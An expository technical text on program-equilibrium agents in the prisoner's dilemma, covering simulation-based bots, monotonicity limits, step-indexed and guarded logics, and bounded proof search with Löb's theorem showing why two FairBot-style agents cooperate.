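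Removing clocks does not rule out agents that wait for ever if necessary and somehow react to getting no answer. OracleBot, for example, runs its opponent against OracleBot and copies the opponent's move, but defects if the run never returns. As a function of the result, it should send C to C and both D and ⊥ to D.

No monotone function can implement OracleBot, which is supposed to defect when the simulation never returns (⊥) and cooperate when the result is C. Suppose that *f* is monotone and *f*(⊥) = D. For any *x*, ⊥ ⊑ *x*, so monotonicity gives D ⊑ *f*(*x*). Since nothing lies strictly above D, *f*(*x*) = D. An agent that defects when the simulation never returns therefore defects whatever the simulation returns. The same proof shows that an agent that cooperates at ⊥ always cooperates.

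An agent that chooses its move from one simulation is a function *f* from {⊥, C, D} to itself, so there are 27 possible tables. If *f*(⊥) = ⊥, the values at C and D can be anything, which gives nine monotone tables. Otherwise, a monotone *f* must be constant, which gives two more. The remaining 16 tables, including OracleBot's, are not monotone.

If each of these 11 agents simulates its opponent playing against it, as MirrorBot does, its outcome in self-play is the least fixed point of its table. The nine agents with *f*(⊥) = ⊥ all get ⊥, and only the two constant agents get a move. One of the nine waits for its simulation to finish and then plays C whatever the result, so two copies of it never cooperate, because neither simulation finishes.

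An agent can act even if one of its simulations never ends, provided it runs another in parallel. Suppose it runs two simulations this way and plays C as soon as either returns C. If the first never returns and the second returns C, the agent plays C. By monotonicity, it would also have played C if the first had returned any value, so its choice does not depend on the first simulation's failure to return.

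The theorem that derives these limits from monotonicity applies only to monotone agents, but some agents can be proved monotone. Suppose a program receives its opponent's run as a chain of `later`s, its own move does not depend on how fast the run is, and it plays D when the chain is endless. It must decide after reading a finite number of `later`s, say *m*. Given a chain that returns C after *m* + 1 steps, it reads the same *m* `later`s and plays D. Since speed makes no difference, it plays D against every run that returns C, and by the same argument against every run that returns D.

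This argument is about programs, but a function in a proof assistant's logic need not be a program. Capretta's fixed-point theorem therefore explicitly requires that any value an operator returns depend on only finitely many results of the function it receives. This condition implies monotonicity. Møgelberg and Zwart likewise note in *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages* (2023) that the coinductive delay monad has fixed points only for continuous maps.

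The second limit does not apply in the same way to agents that read source code. We can add an agent that defects if its opponent's text is `mirror` and cooperates otherwise. It distinguishes `mirror`, whose self-play never ends, from CooperateBot by recognising the text, without any simulation. The function `step` must be monotone only in the table `r`. The programs `p` and `q` are finite data, which an agent may inspect freely.

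### Definition by cases on halting

A mathematician might object that OracleBot's behaviour is perfectly well defined. Classically, every run either returns or does not, so we can specify a move for each case. Using the relation `Plays`, we can even write such a definition in Lean:

```
noncomputable def verdict (p q : Prog) : Move :=
  if Plays p q C then C else D
```

`verdict p q` is C if `p` cooperates with `q`, and D if `p` defects or never returns. We can define this in Lean using excluded middle, with the definition marked `noncomputable` so that Lean doesn't produce an executable program for it. We can prove that the verdict for two MirrorBots is D.

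The definition is correct, but `verdict` is not an agent. It describes a match from outside, as an observer who knew the whole run would. It is not an element of `Prog`, so nobody can enter it in the tournament and no opponent can simulate it. An ordinary program could compute the verdicts for our four programs, but for a language that can express every computation, this would take an oracle, a hypothetical machine that solves the halting problem.

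Suppose we nevertheless add an instruction that consults the oracle. SpoilerBot runs its opponent against SpoilerBot and plays the opposite move, but cooperates if the run never returns. When it plays itself, its table sends ⊥ to C, C to D and D to C, so no element of `Move⊥` is a solution. If the match never returned, SpoilerBot would cooperate, and the match would return. ContraryBot caused the same contradiction in `Move`, but adding ⊥ no longer removes it. Excluded middle does not help either, since all three cases fail.

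An oracle can consistently answer questions about programs that do not use it. We could define JudgeBot, which defects if its opponent would run forever against MirrorBot, and otherwise copies the opponent's move in that match. If the opponent is an ordinary program, the oracle can answer. When JudgeBot plays MirrorBot, the oracle's answer is that two MirrorBots never finish, so JudgeBot defects. But MirrorBot chooses its own move by running JudgeBot, so the computer that runs MirrorBot needs an oracle too. Both players then run on a stronger machine than the one the oracle answers questions about.

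The partial elements of Escardó and Knapp allow a version of OracleBot without classical logic. Given an outcome with proposition P, we form a new outcome whose proposition is "P or not P". Its value is the original move if P holds, and D if P is false. This map sends C to C, D to D and ⊥ to D, as OracleBot should, but it is not monotone, so a modeller using this type has to impose monotonicity on agents separately.

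This construction fails in the quotient of the delay monad because a new outcome has to come from a run, and we have no run that returns D exactly when another run never ends. We could supply one by assuming the limited principle of omniscience, which states that every infinite sequence of bits either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. If we write a 0 for each step before a run returns and a 1 when it does, we can use the principle to distinguish runs that return from runs that never end. Veltri also uses the principle to make the quotient a monad, so the same assumption would both remove the difficulty with chaining and let us define OracleBot's response to ⊥. However, it wouldn't give us a program that computes this response.

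## Step-indexing: letting each agent see only an earlier stage of the other

In the rejected type `Agent := Agent → Move`, an agent can examine everything about its opponent, including how the opponent examines the agent. Step-indexing splits this examination into numbered stages. At stage 5 an agent sees only what its opponent is like at stage 4, and at stage 0 it sees nothing, so the regress always ends. *Iris on Indirection Theory* (2026) describes the technique as breaking apparently circular definitions by stratifying them with a natural number, the index.

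Fuel and a step index both count down to zero, but fuel limits how long a computation may run, while an index measures how many steps a statement holds for. Two MirrorBots count as cooperators, defectors, or a pair whose match never ends, depending on which statements we choose to describe them.

### Statements that hold up to an index

In step-indexed logic, a statement is the set of natural numbers, called indices, at which it holds. The set must be closed downwards, so a statement that holds at 7 also holds at 0 to 6. A statement is true if it holds at every index, as `True` does. `False` holds at no index, and every other statement holds only at the indices below some number.

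We can think of the index as the number of steps available for finding a mistake. *A Higher-Order Logic for Concurrent Termination-Preserving Refinement* (2017) explains that a program's specification holds at index *n* if the program runs without error for up to *n* steps and, if it finishes within them, its result is as specified. Allowing more steps may reveal a new mistake but cannot remove one already found, so the set of indices at which the specification holds is closed downwards.

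The later modality ▷ shifts a statement by one index:

- ▷P holds at 0, whatever P is.
- ▷P holds at *n* + 1 if P holds at *n*.

For example, ▷`False` holds only at step 0, and ▷▷`False` holds only at steps 0 and 1. P always implies ▷P, because P is closed downwards. The converse can fail, since ▷`False` holds at step 0 but `False` does not.

"P implies Q" holds at *n* if, at every index from 0 to *n*, Q holds whenever P does. If we checked only *n*, an implication might not be closed downwards. For example, "▷`False` implies `False`" would hold at index 1, where ▷`False` fails, but not at index 0, where ▷`False` holds.

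The Löb rule states that if ▷P implies P, then P is true. To prove a statement, we may therefore assume that it already holds one step later. The proof is by induction on the index:

- At 0, ▷P holds by definition. Since ▷P implies P, P holds at 0 as well.
- Suppose P holds at *n*. Then ▷P holds at *n* + 1, and therefore so does P.

The Löb rule resembles the general fixpoint operator of type `(A → A) → A`, which would prove every statement because "A implies A" always holds. The Löb rule instead requires a proof of "▷P implies P", which is not always available. When P is `False`, this premise fails at index 0, so the rule cannot prove `False`. It has the same form as Löb's theorem about provability, with "later" in place of "provable".

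### Where the idea came from

In *A Modality for Recursion*, Nakano (2000) proposed a logic for formulas that refer to themselves, even negatively. Such formulas lead to Russell's paradox in ordinary logic, but his modality prevents it. According to nLab's *guarded recursion*, this was the first "later" modality.

*An Indexed Model of Recursive Types for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and McAllester, 2000) uses numerical indices to define recursive types. The definition was meant for proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of an untrusted program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Such proofs need a definition of recursive types simple enough to reduce to basic mathematics. Appel and McAllester defined a type as a set of pairs (*k*, *v*), where *k* is an index and *v* is a value. A pair belongs to the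 type if *v* behaves like an element of it in every computation of at most *k* steps.

One of their examples closely resembles our agents. It uses a type α that equals α → `Empty`, which is the rejected agent type with `Empty` in place of `Move`. Whether a function belongs to α for *k* steps depends only on what belongs to α for fewer steps, so the definition is not circular. With this type they prove that the program (λ*x*. *x x*)(λ*x*. *x x*) has type `Empty`. The program applies a self-applying function to itself and turns into itself at every step, as MirrorBot's match against itself does. In their system, a program has a type if it never gets stuck and any value it returns belongs to the type. A program that runs forever without getting stuck therefore has every type, including `Empty`, so the result is not a contradiction.

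*A Very Modal Model of a Modern, Major, General Type System*, by Appel, Melliès and colleagues, recast the method in a modal logic, with proofs checked in Coq. *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory*, by Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues (2012), extended the operator ▷ from statements to all types. Guarded type theories build this operator into the language, and Møgelberg and Zwart formalised some of their results with an Agda library for it. In Rocq, the best-known implementation of step-indexing is Iris, a framework for verifying programs that share memory. *Iris on Indirection Theory* puts a faithful port of Iris to Lean at about 60,000 lines, and offers a smaller foundation for the core of the logic.

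### A guarded type with only two agents

For Birkedal and colleagues, a type is a sequence of sets, one for each index, together with maps that take each element at one index to its restriction at the previous index. The set at index *n* is what the type looks like to someone with at most *n* steps to reason about it. We start the indices at 0, as Møgelberg and Zwart do, although Birkedal and colleagues start at 1. At index 0, ▷X has a single element, which carries no information. At index *n* + 1, ▷X is the same set as X at index *n*.

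We can now put a guard on the agent type:

```
Agent = ▷Agent → Move
```

`Agent` is still to the left of the arrow, which the positivity check forbids. But Birkedal and colleagues prove that equations of this kind have exactly one solution, up to relabelling, if the type being defined appears only under ▷. The set at each index depends only on the sets at smaller indices, so we can build the sets in order of index.

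To see what this type contains, compare it with a simpler hierarchy that Lean accepts without any modality:

```
def Level : Nat → Type
  | 0     => Move
  | n + 1 => Level n → Move
```

An element of `Level 0` is a move. An element of `Level 1` responds to a move, and an element of `Level 2` responds to an element of `Level 1`. The levels have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 elements, and so on, so agents can respond to their opponents in many ways. But an agent of level 2 can only play against opponents of level 1, so it can never play against a copy of itself.

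In the guarded type, one agent exists at all stages and can therefore play against itself. It consists of functions *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, where *f*₀ receives no information and *f*ₙ₊₁ receives the opponent's behaviour up to stage *n*. If we remove the last stage from the input of *f*ₙ₊₁ and give the rest to *f*ₙ, both functions must return the same move, because a move is plain data that does not depend on the index.

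This requirement leaves the type with exactly two elements, CooperateBot and DefectBot. By agreement, *f*ₙ₊₁ returns the same move as *f*ₙ, and so on down to *f*₀. Since *f*₀ receives no information about the opponent, it returns one fixed move against everyone, and all the other functions must return that move too.

If we try to add MirrorBot, we first have to choose its move at stage 0. Suppose we choose C. At stage 1, MirrorBot can see that DefectBot plays D and should copy it, but under the agreement requirement it must still play C. If we choose D instead, the same problem arises against CooperateBot.

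The guarded equation is therefore consistent, but it cannot describe agents that respond to each other. Cantor's counting argument does not rule it out, because there are only two functions from ▷`Agent` to `Move`, and `Agent` has two elements to represent them.

### Answers that arrive later

MirrorBot needs a way to give no answer at stage 0 without committing itself to a move. Møgelberg and Zwart use a guarded version of the delay monad, in which whatever follows a `later` is available only one step later. With it, our agents become:

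```
Run   = now Move | later (▷Run)
Agent = ▷Agent → Run

mirror   y = later (y mirror)
contrary y = later (map opposite (y contrary))
```

The code leaves out the operations that move data one step into the future. The opponent `y` is available one step later, so `y mirror` is also a run available one step later, which is what `later` accepts.

An agent of this type can respond to its opponent, but only after at least one step. If its result at stage 0 is `now C`, it plays C against everyone, by the same argument as for the previous type. An agent that takes its opponent into account must therefore begin with `later`.

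When MirrorBot plays itself, its run *x* satisfies *x* = `later` *x*. The only solution is the endless chain of `later`s, the same result as with the coinductive delay monad. This time, ContraryBot's line needs neither a flag nor sizes, because `map` keeps every `later` in place and its type records that. The function `skip`, which removes a `later`, doesn't type-check because the value it would return is available only one step later.

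Every recursive definition in the guarded setting has exactly one solution, so we no longer have to pick the least of many, as we did with the partiality monad. Møgelberg and Zwart point out that the guarded delay monad has a fixed-point operator for all functions, without the continuity condition that the coinductive version requires, because the types already prevent a function's output at one stage from depending on its input at later stages. They recover ordinary coinductive runs by indexing ▷ with a clock and requiring a run to exist for every clock.

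These definitions apply the Löb rule to data. A guarded definition of an element of X has type `(▷X → X) → X`, and *Classifying topoi in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions on ▷, such definitions are available exactly when the Löb rule holds. Despite this equivalence, the same program behaves differently when we describe its moves with statements instead of data.

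### When cooperating is a statement

Suppose an agent returns a step-indexed statement, "I cooperate", instead of a move. The agent cooperates if the statement is true.

```
Agent = ▷Agent → Prop

mirror y = ▷ (y mirror)
```

CooperateBot returns `True` and DefectBot returns `False`. MirrorBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it one step later.

This type has many more than two elements. Unlike a move, which has to be the same at every stage, a statement may hold at stage 0 and fail at stage 1. MirrorBot can therefore start with "I cooperate" at stage 0 and withdraw it at stage 1 when it sees DefectBot. Putting ▷ in front of a statement that is available later also turns it into one that is available now. For moves, the only functions that do this ignore their input.

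Let P be the statement that MirrorBot cooperates with itself. Its code gives P = ▷P, so ▷P implies P, and P is true by the Löb rule. Two MirrorBots therefore cooperate and earn 2 each.

If the statement is "I defect" instead, CooperateBot returns `False` and DefectBot returns `True`. MirrorBot's code stays the same, because copying a defection works like copying a cooperation. If Q is the statement that MirrorBot defects against itself, then Q = ▷Q, and the Löb rule proves Q. So the two MirrorBots defect and earn 0 each.

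| Match | Indices where "I cooperate" holds | Indices where "I defect" holds |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot against CooperateBot | all | only 0 |
| MirrorBot against DefectBot | only 0 | all |
| MirrorBot against MirrorBot | all | all |

The two encodings agree on both matches that halt, but they differ on the endless one because every statement under ▷ holds at index 0. Whichever statement we choose therefore holds there, and MirrorBot carries it to every later index. Choosing the statement has the same effect as choosing the default move in an evaluator with fuel, but it is easier to overlook because the definition doesn't mention a default.

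The answer also depends on each look using up at least one step. Without ▷, MirrorBot's equation would be P = P, which every statement satisfies. Using more than one step doesn't change the answer, since P = ▷▷P also has only `True` as a solution. *Transfinite Step-Indexing* notes that in the usual models, each unfolding of such an equation must coincide with a program step, which causes trouble when the number of unfoldings has no fixed bound. For MirrorBot the two coincide naturally, because each look starts a new run.

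The Löb rule alone does not guarantee sensible behaviour. *Classifying topoi in synthetic guarded domain theory* mentions a trivial model in which ▷ turns every type into a type with one element. The Löb rule holds there, but so does ▷P for every P, so MirrorBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. Step-indexing gives the right answer for matches that halt because ▷P at *n* + 1 depends on P at *n*.

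### ContraryBot and negation

In this logic, "not P" means "P implies `False`", so the obvious way to write ContraryBot is:

```
contrary y = not (▷ (y contrary))
```

A statement that begins with ▷ always holds at index 0, so its negation fails there. Since statements are closed downwards, the negation fails at every index. Therefore, when ContraryBot plays against itself, its statement "I cooperate" is `False`.

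But the argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so this ContraryBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot either, although the original program returns C against DefectBot. We wanted an agent that does the opposite of its opponent, but we wrote DefectBot instead. If the statement is "I defect", the same line gives CooperateBot.

Moving the negation inside ▷ repairs the matches that halt:

```
contrary y = ▷ (not (y contrary))
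```

ContraryBot cooperates with DefectBot because the statement is then ▷(not `False`), which is true. It doesn't cooperate with CooperateBot because the statement is then ▷(not `True`), which holds only at step 0. The order of ▷ and "not" matters because, as Birkedal and colleagues prove, ▷ commutes with "and", "or" and "implies" but doesn't preserve `False`. ▷(not P) therefore means "▷P implies ▷`False`", which is weaker than "▷P implies `False`".

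ContraryBot still doesn't cooperate with itself. Its statement P now satisfies P = ▷(not P), so P holds at 0. It fails at 1, because that would require "not P" to hold at 0, where P holds. It also fails at every higher index, because negation checks all smaller indices, including 0. If we count any statement that isn't true as a refusal, two ContraryBots defect when the statement is "I cooperate" and cooperate when it is "I defect", the reverse of what two MirrorBots did.

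ContraryBot's definition is consistent, even though it seems to negate itself, because P and ▷P are different statements. Only an equation such as P = not P would be impossible. This is how Nakano's modality permits negative self-reference.

If negation looked at only one index at a time, ContraryBot's statement would hold at 0, fail at 1, hold at 2 and so on, matching the moves that the fuel evaluator gives two ContraryBots when the default is C. Step-indexed logic doesn't allow this set of indices as a statement, because it is not closed downwards. As the index grows, an agent can switch from cooperating to defecting but can't switch back. For the same reason, this encoding can't express CautiousBot, which defects when it has too little fuel to check its opponent and cooperates when it has enough.

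We can avoid negation and the choice between the two statements by having each agent return both. CooperateBot returns the pair (`True`, `False`), and DefectBot returns (`False`, `True`). MirrorBot puts ▷ in front of both parts of its opponent's pair. ContraryBot does the same and swaps them. This gives the correct result for every match that halts. In each of the three endless matches, both statements are true. For example, when ContraryBot plays itself, its two statements *c* and *d* satisfy *c* = ▷*d* and *d* = ▷*c*, and induction shows that both hold at every index.

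The statement about C means that no number of steps will show the agent playing anything other than C, and the statement about D means the same for D. They cannot mean "I play C" and "I play D", because an agent cannot play both moves in one match.

### Never wrong, and never finished

Birkedal and colleagues define a predicate with this weaker meaning. The predicate holds for a program and a condition on results if the program has already finished with a result that meets the condition, or if it can take a step after which the predicate holds one step later. This guarantees that the program never gets stuck and that any result it returns meets the condition. They note that, by the Löb rule, a program that steps to itself satisfies the predicate for every condition. For two MirrorBots, we can therefore prove both "if this match returns a move, the move is C" and "if this match returns a move,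 the move is D", which are both true because the match never returns a move.

The fuel evaluator shows the same distinction. If "the match has returned C with *n* units of fuel" is true for some *n*, it is also true for every larger *n*. If "the match has not returned D with *n* units of fuel" is true for some *n*, it is also true for every smaller *n*. A match between two MirrorBots returns neither move with any amount of fuel, so the first statement is false for every *n* and the second is true for every *n*. Step-indexed statements are of the second kind, so calling two MirrorBots cooperators because such a statement holds treats never defecting as cooperating.

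This is reasonable in some situations. If C means leaving a neighbour alone and D means attacking, an agent that computes for ever has left its neighbour alone. But if C means sending a payment and D means withholding it, an agent that computes for ever has withheld the payment, so the statement "I defect" suits the situation better.

In computer science, a safety property is a claim that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. In *Transfinite Step-Indexing for Termination*, Spies, Krishnaswami and Dreyer report the conventional wisdom that step-indexed models of a single program are good only for safety properties, because they support reasoning only about finite traces. A finite part of a run can show that an agent has defected, but not that an agent will never move, since the move might come one step later.

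A claim with an explicit deadline is a safety property, though. *Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "this program terminates in *n* steps", which we can settle by looking at the first *n* steps. We can therefore use ordinary step-indexing to prove that MirrorBot moves within two steps against CooperateBot. It is harder to prove that MirrorBot eventually moves, without a bound on the number of steps.

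We might try "there is a number *n* such that the match returns a move within *n* steps". For two MirrorBots, every step leads to another `later`, so "the match returns within *n* steps" amounts to `False` with *n* copies of ▷ in front of it. That statement holds only at indices below *n*, so no single *n* makes it hold at every index. But the claim that some *n* exists does hold at every index, because we can choose a different *n* at each one, such as 11 at index 10 and 1,001 at index 1,000. We can therefore prove in the logic that two MirrorBots eventually move, although their match never returns a move.

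Spies and colleagues use the formula "there is an *n* such that ▷ applied *n* times to `False` holds" to show that ordinary step-indexing lacks what they call the existential property: if "there is an *x* such that A(*x*)" is true in the logic, then A(*x*) is true in the logic for some particular *x*. The property fails for this formula because the choice of *n* may change with the index.

The same failure affects comparisons between programs. In another of their examples, one program loops forever, and another picks a natural number, runs for that many steps and stops. In step-indexed logic, the second counts as able to match the first step for step, even though all its runs end, because for any index it could have picked a larger number.

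### Indices beyond the natural numbers

Spies and colleagues restore the existential property by using ordinals as indices instead of natural numbers. The ordinals continue past the natural numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. ▷P now holds at an index if P holds at every smaller index, which gives the same result as before when the index is a natural number.

For two MirrorBots, the claim that some *n* exists still holds at every natural number, but it fails at ω, where *n* would have to be larger than every other natural number. The logic therefore no longer proves that the match ends. For MirrorBot against CooperateBot, the claim remains true because *n* = 2 works at every ordinal. With sufficiently large ordinals, the existential property holds in general.

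Indexing by ordinals instead of natural numbers does not change the result when moves are statements. P = ▷P still has `True` as its only solution, now by induction over the ordinals, so two MirrorBots still cooperate in one encoding and defect in the other. Ordinals let us state correctly that an agent eventually moves, but P = ▷P does not include that claim.

To prove that a program ends, Spies and colleagues pair it with an ordinal that must decrease as the program runs. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the program must stop. Lean's well-founded recursion similarly requires a decreasing quantity, and MirrorBot's match against itself has neither. The ordinal method is more flexible than setting a step limit in advance. Suppose an agent asks its opponent for a number and runs that many simulations of CooperateBot. No natural number bounds the length of all its matches, but the ordinal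 can start at ω and drop to a natural number once the opponent answers.

Extending the indices to larger ordinals invalidates a rule of ordinary step-indexed logic: if "there is an *x* such that A(*x*)" holds later, and *x* ranges over a type such as the natural numbers, then there is an *x* such that A(*x*) holds later. For example, the claim that two MirrorBots return within some *n* steps holds at every index below ω, so the claim with ▷ in front holds at ω. But no single *n* works at ω, even with the extra ▷. *Modular termination verification with a higher-order concurrent separation logic (Intermediate report)* (2022) lists this rule and a similar one for splitting memory between parts of a program as the two that transfinite Iris loses. Spies and colleagues also leave liveness proofs about concurrent programs to future work, which matters for agents that run several simulations in parallel.

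Some claims about agents cannot be proved with a single index, however large. For example, in a game with infinitely many rounds, we may want to prove that both programs eventually move in every round. *Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (2024) describes such "always-eventually" properties as a fundamental limitation of step-indexing, including the transfinite kind, because these properties need several nested inductions and step-indexing has only one index.

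## Bounded proof search in place of simulation

In the encodings so far, MirrorBot learned its opponent's move by running the opponent, so a match between two MirrorBots never finished. An agent can instead search for a proof of what its opponent will do. If it considers only proofs up to a fixed length, it always halts, even against an opponent that does the same. A game between two such agents therefore always has an outcome, but working out that outcome requires a theorem of logic.

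### A search that must end

The search is a simple loop:

```
proof_search(k, statement):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof of statement:
            return True
    return False
```

The number `k` is the proof budget. There are finitely many texts of at most `k` characters, and checking each one takes finitely many steps, so the loop ends for every budget and every statement. The statement can be about a program that runs its own search with the same budget. This causes no infinite regress, because the loop never runs that program. The program's source code appears only as text inside the statement, and the checker only tests whether each line of a proof follows the rules of logic.

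Critch and colleagues build two agents from this loop:

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent plays C against DupocBot(k)"):
        return C
    else:
        return D

CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent plays D against CupodBot(k)"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The names stand for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) calls the first agent FairBot.

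The loop is total but very slow. It tries every combination of Python's 100 printable characters, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ such texts of 50 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorems don't depend on the order of the search, so an agent that tried the right proof first would finish at once. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a cleverer search, written in a proof assistant, could halt and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

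Both agents rely on a sound proof system, which proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate and DupocBot never gets −1. Similarly, CupodBot defects only against opponents that defect, so it never gets 3. Against DefectBot, DupocBot defects with any budget, because the statement it tries to prove is false. Against CooperateBot, it cooperates once `k` is large enough for the proof to fit.

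DupocBot also halts against programs that run for ever. It finds no proof that such a program plays C, so it defects. OracleBot was meant to do the same while copying the move of every opponent that halts, but no monotone agent can do both. DupocBot reads source code, and it doesn't copy every move correctly. If an opponent would cooperate but the shortest proof of this is longer than `k`, DupocBot still defects.

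### What two DupocBots do

Each DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Two DupocBots cooperate if their budget is large enough. This is surprising because such a proof seems to have to show that the other finds a proof, which would have to show that the first finds a proof, and so on, until the budget runs out and both defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two agents would do, and all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Later, about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty told Critch and colleagues that the agents would defect.

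Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself, and let □ₖp(k) be the statement that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. DupocBot's code gives p(k) ↔ □ₖp(k), where ↔ means "exactly when". Like MirrorBot's equation *x* = *x*, this seems to allow two outcomes: either the proof exists and both agents cooperate, or it doesn't and both defect. The proof system determines whether a proof of that length exists, so only one of these outcomes is possible.

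Löb's theorem, the counterpart of the step-indexed Löb rule, is about statements of this kind. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. A proof that the hypothesis is true if it is provable would lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, even though the conditional statement seems harmless.

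DupocBot needs a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof lengths. Suppose the system proves that □ₖp(k) implies p(k) for all k above some number. Then, by the bounded theorem, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for all sufficiently large k. In the argument below, a proof is "short" if it fits within a limit that grows a little faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as (log k)² symbols.

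1. The system can verify from DupocBot's code that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true.
2. There is a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". A statement can refer to itself by a method much like the one that lets MirrorBot contain its own source code.
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has a short proof. With a few more symbols, we get a proof of the equivalent statement, "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".
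4. We can also check the short proof line by line inside the system. This gives a second proof, which shows that ψ(k) has a short proof.
5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give a proof of p(k). For large k it has at most k symbols, so p(k) is true by step 1.
6. We have now shown that if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true. This is what ψ(k) states, so we have proved ψ(k), for all large k at once.
7. The proof in step 6 has a fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, we need only enough extra symbols to write k, which is about log k. So ψ(k) has a short proof for large k, and p(k) follows by step 6.

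Steps 1 to 7 also form a single proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Applied to a particular large k, the proof easily fits within k symbols, so each DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates. We never assumed that either agent cooperates.

### The assumptions behind the proof

Critch and colleagues assume that the proof system has four properties. Duclaux and colleagues work in a specific system based on Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and don't have to assume any of the four.

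| Assumption | Use in the argument | In Duclaux and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas can express every computable function | Describing programs and constructing ψ | True, because the system extends Peano Arithmetic |
| Writing the number k takes about log k symbols | Step 7 | True, because numbers are in binary |
| Proofs can introduce abbreviations | Keeping combined proofs short | Not needed |
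| Checking a proof of n symbols takes a proof of at most a constant times n symbols | Step 4 | Replaced by a theorem with a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 |

The weaker bound is enough because step 4 only checks short proofs. If "short" means at most (log k)² symbols, the check takes about (log k)³² symbols, which is less than k once k is large enough. With logarithms to base 2 and all constant factors ignored, k has to exceed 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This is only what this version of the argument guarantees, and a much smaller budget might be enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a sufficient budget exists but don't calculate it.

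Critch proves that any two agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if their proof-search budgets are large enough and grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. Unlike two copies of Tennenholtz's program, the agents can have different code and different budgets.

### The default move and the other test programs

The bounded theorem also applies to CupodBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A proof that two CupodBots defect makes them defect, so for large budgets such a proof exists and both defect. They get 0 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each, even though CupodBot's policy of cooperating when its search fails seems friendlier.

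With fuel, two MirrorBots always played the default move. Two DupocBots instead play C, although their default is D, and two CupodBots play D, although their default is C.

We can also play the original simulators against DupocBot. MirrorBot runs DupocBot, which always halts, so the game has an outcome. MirrorBot cooperates exactly when DupocBot does, so if DupocBot finds a proof that MirrorBot cooperates, both cooperate. By the bounded theorem, DupocBot finds such a proof once its budget is large enough.

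ContraryBot also runs DupocBot, and plays the opposite move. If DupocBot found a proof that ContraryBot cooperates, DupocBot would cooperate and ContraryBot would defect, so the system would have proved a false statement. A sound system has no such proof, so DupocBot defects and ContraryBot cooperates, whatever the budget. The statement "ContraryBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. Gödel used a similar statement, without the limit on length, to prove his incompleteness theorem.

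A match between two MirrorBots still never halts. Proof search makes a match halt only if at least one player uses it instead of simulation.

### Agents with no limit on proof length

Barasz and colleagues studied agents that cooperate or defect depending on whether certain statements have a proof of any length. They called these agents modal agents, because modal logic describes their moves. Their FairBot is DupocBot without a limit on its proof search. No computer can run it, since a search through all proofs never ends if no proof exists. But a short calculation shows what modal agents would do, and Critch and colleagues report that a Haskell program that does this calculation is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of them.

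The calculation replaces proof search with numbered levels. Here □P means that P has a proof of any length, and ¬P means "not P".

- □P holds at a level if P holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □P always holds there.
- Negation works as in ordinary logic at each level, so ¬P holds at a level exactly when P fails at that level.
- A statement about an agent's move is true if it holds at all sufficiently high levels, and provable if it holds at every level.

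Level 0 describes a proof system that proves everything, including contradictions. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it is not such a system, so a provable statement must also hold at level 0.

Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates against itself. Its code gives p ↔ □p. At level 0, □p holds automatically, so p holds. At level 1, □p holds because p held at level 0, so p holds again. The same is true at every later level, so the two FairBots cooperate.

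For ContraryBot against FairBot, let p be the statement that ContraryBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates if p is provable, and ContraryBot does the opposite of FairBot, so p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p holds, so p is false. At every later level, □p fails because p was false at level 0, so p is true. ContraryBot therefore cooperates, but p is not provable, so FairBot defects. DupocBot, whose proof search is bounded, gave the same result.

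CupodBot with no limit on its proof search is no harder to model. When it plays FairBot, FairBot cooperates if CupodBot provably cooperates, and CupodBot defects if FairBot provably defects.

| Level | FairBot | CupodBot without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 and above | D | C |

Both searches succeed at level 0. They fail at level 1 and every higher level, because at level 0 CupodBot did not cooperate and FairBot did not defect. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

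The calculation always halts. As the level rises, a statement that begins with □ can only change from true to false. The agents' code contains finitely many such statements, and when none of them changes from one level to the next, none will change again.

### Levels and step-indexing

A level looks much like a step index, and □ and ▷ follow the same rule for statements that are closed downwards. But in the calculation with levels, whether "not P" holds at a level depends only on whether P holds at that level, whereas in step-indexed logic it also depends on all smaller indices.

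This changes the solution of ContraryBot's equation. When our first step-indexed ContraryBot played itself, its equation was P = not ▷P, and P was false at every index. With levels, the equation is p ↔ ¬□p, and p is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. A modal agent can therefore defect at level 0 and cooperate at all later levels. This is impossible in step-indexing, where a statement that is true at one index is also true at every smaller index.

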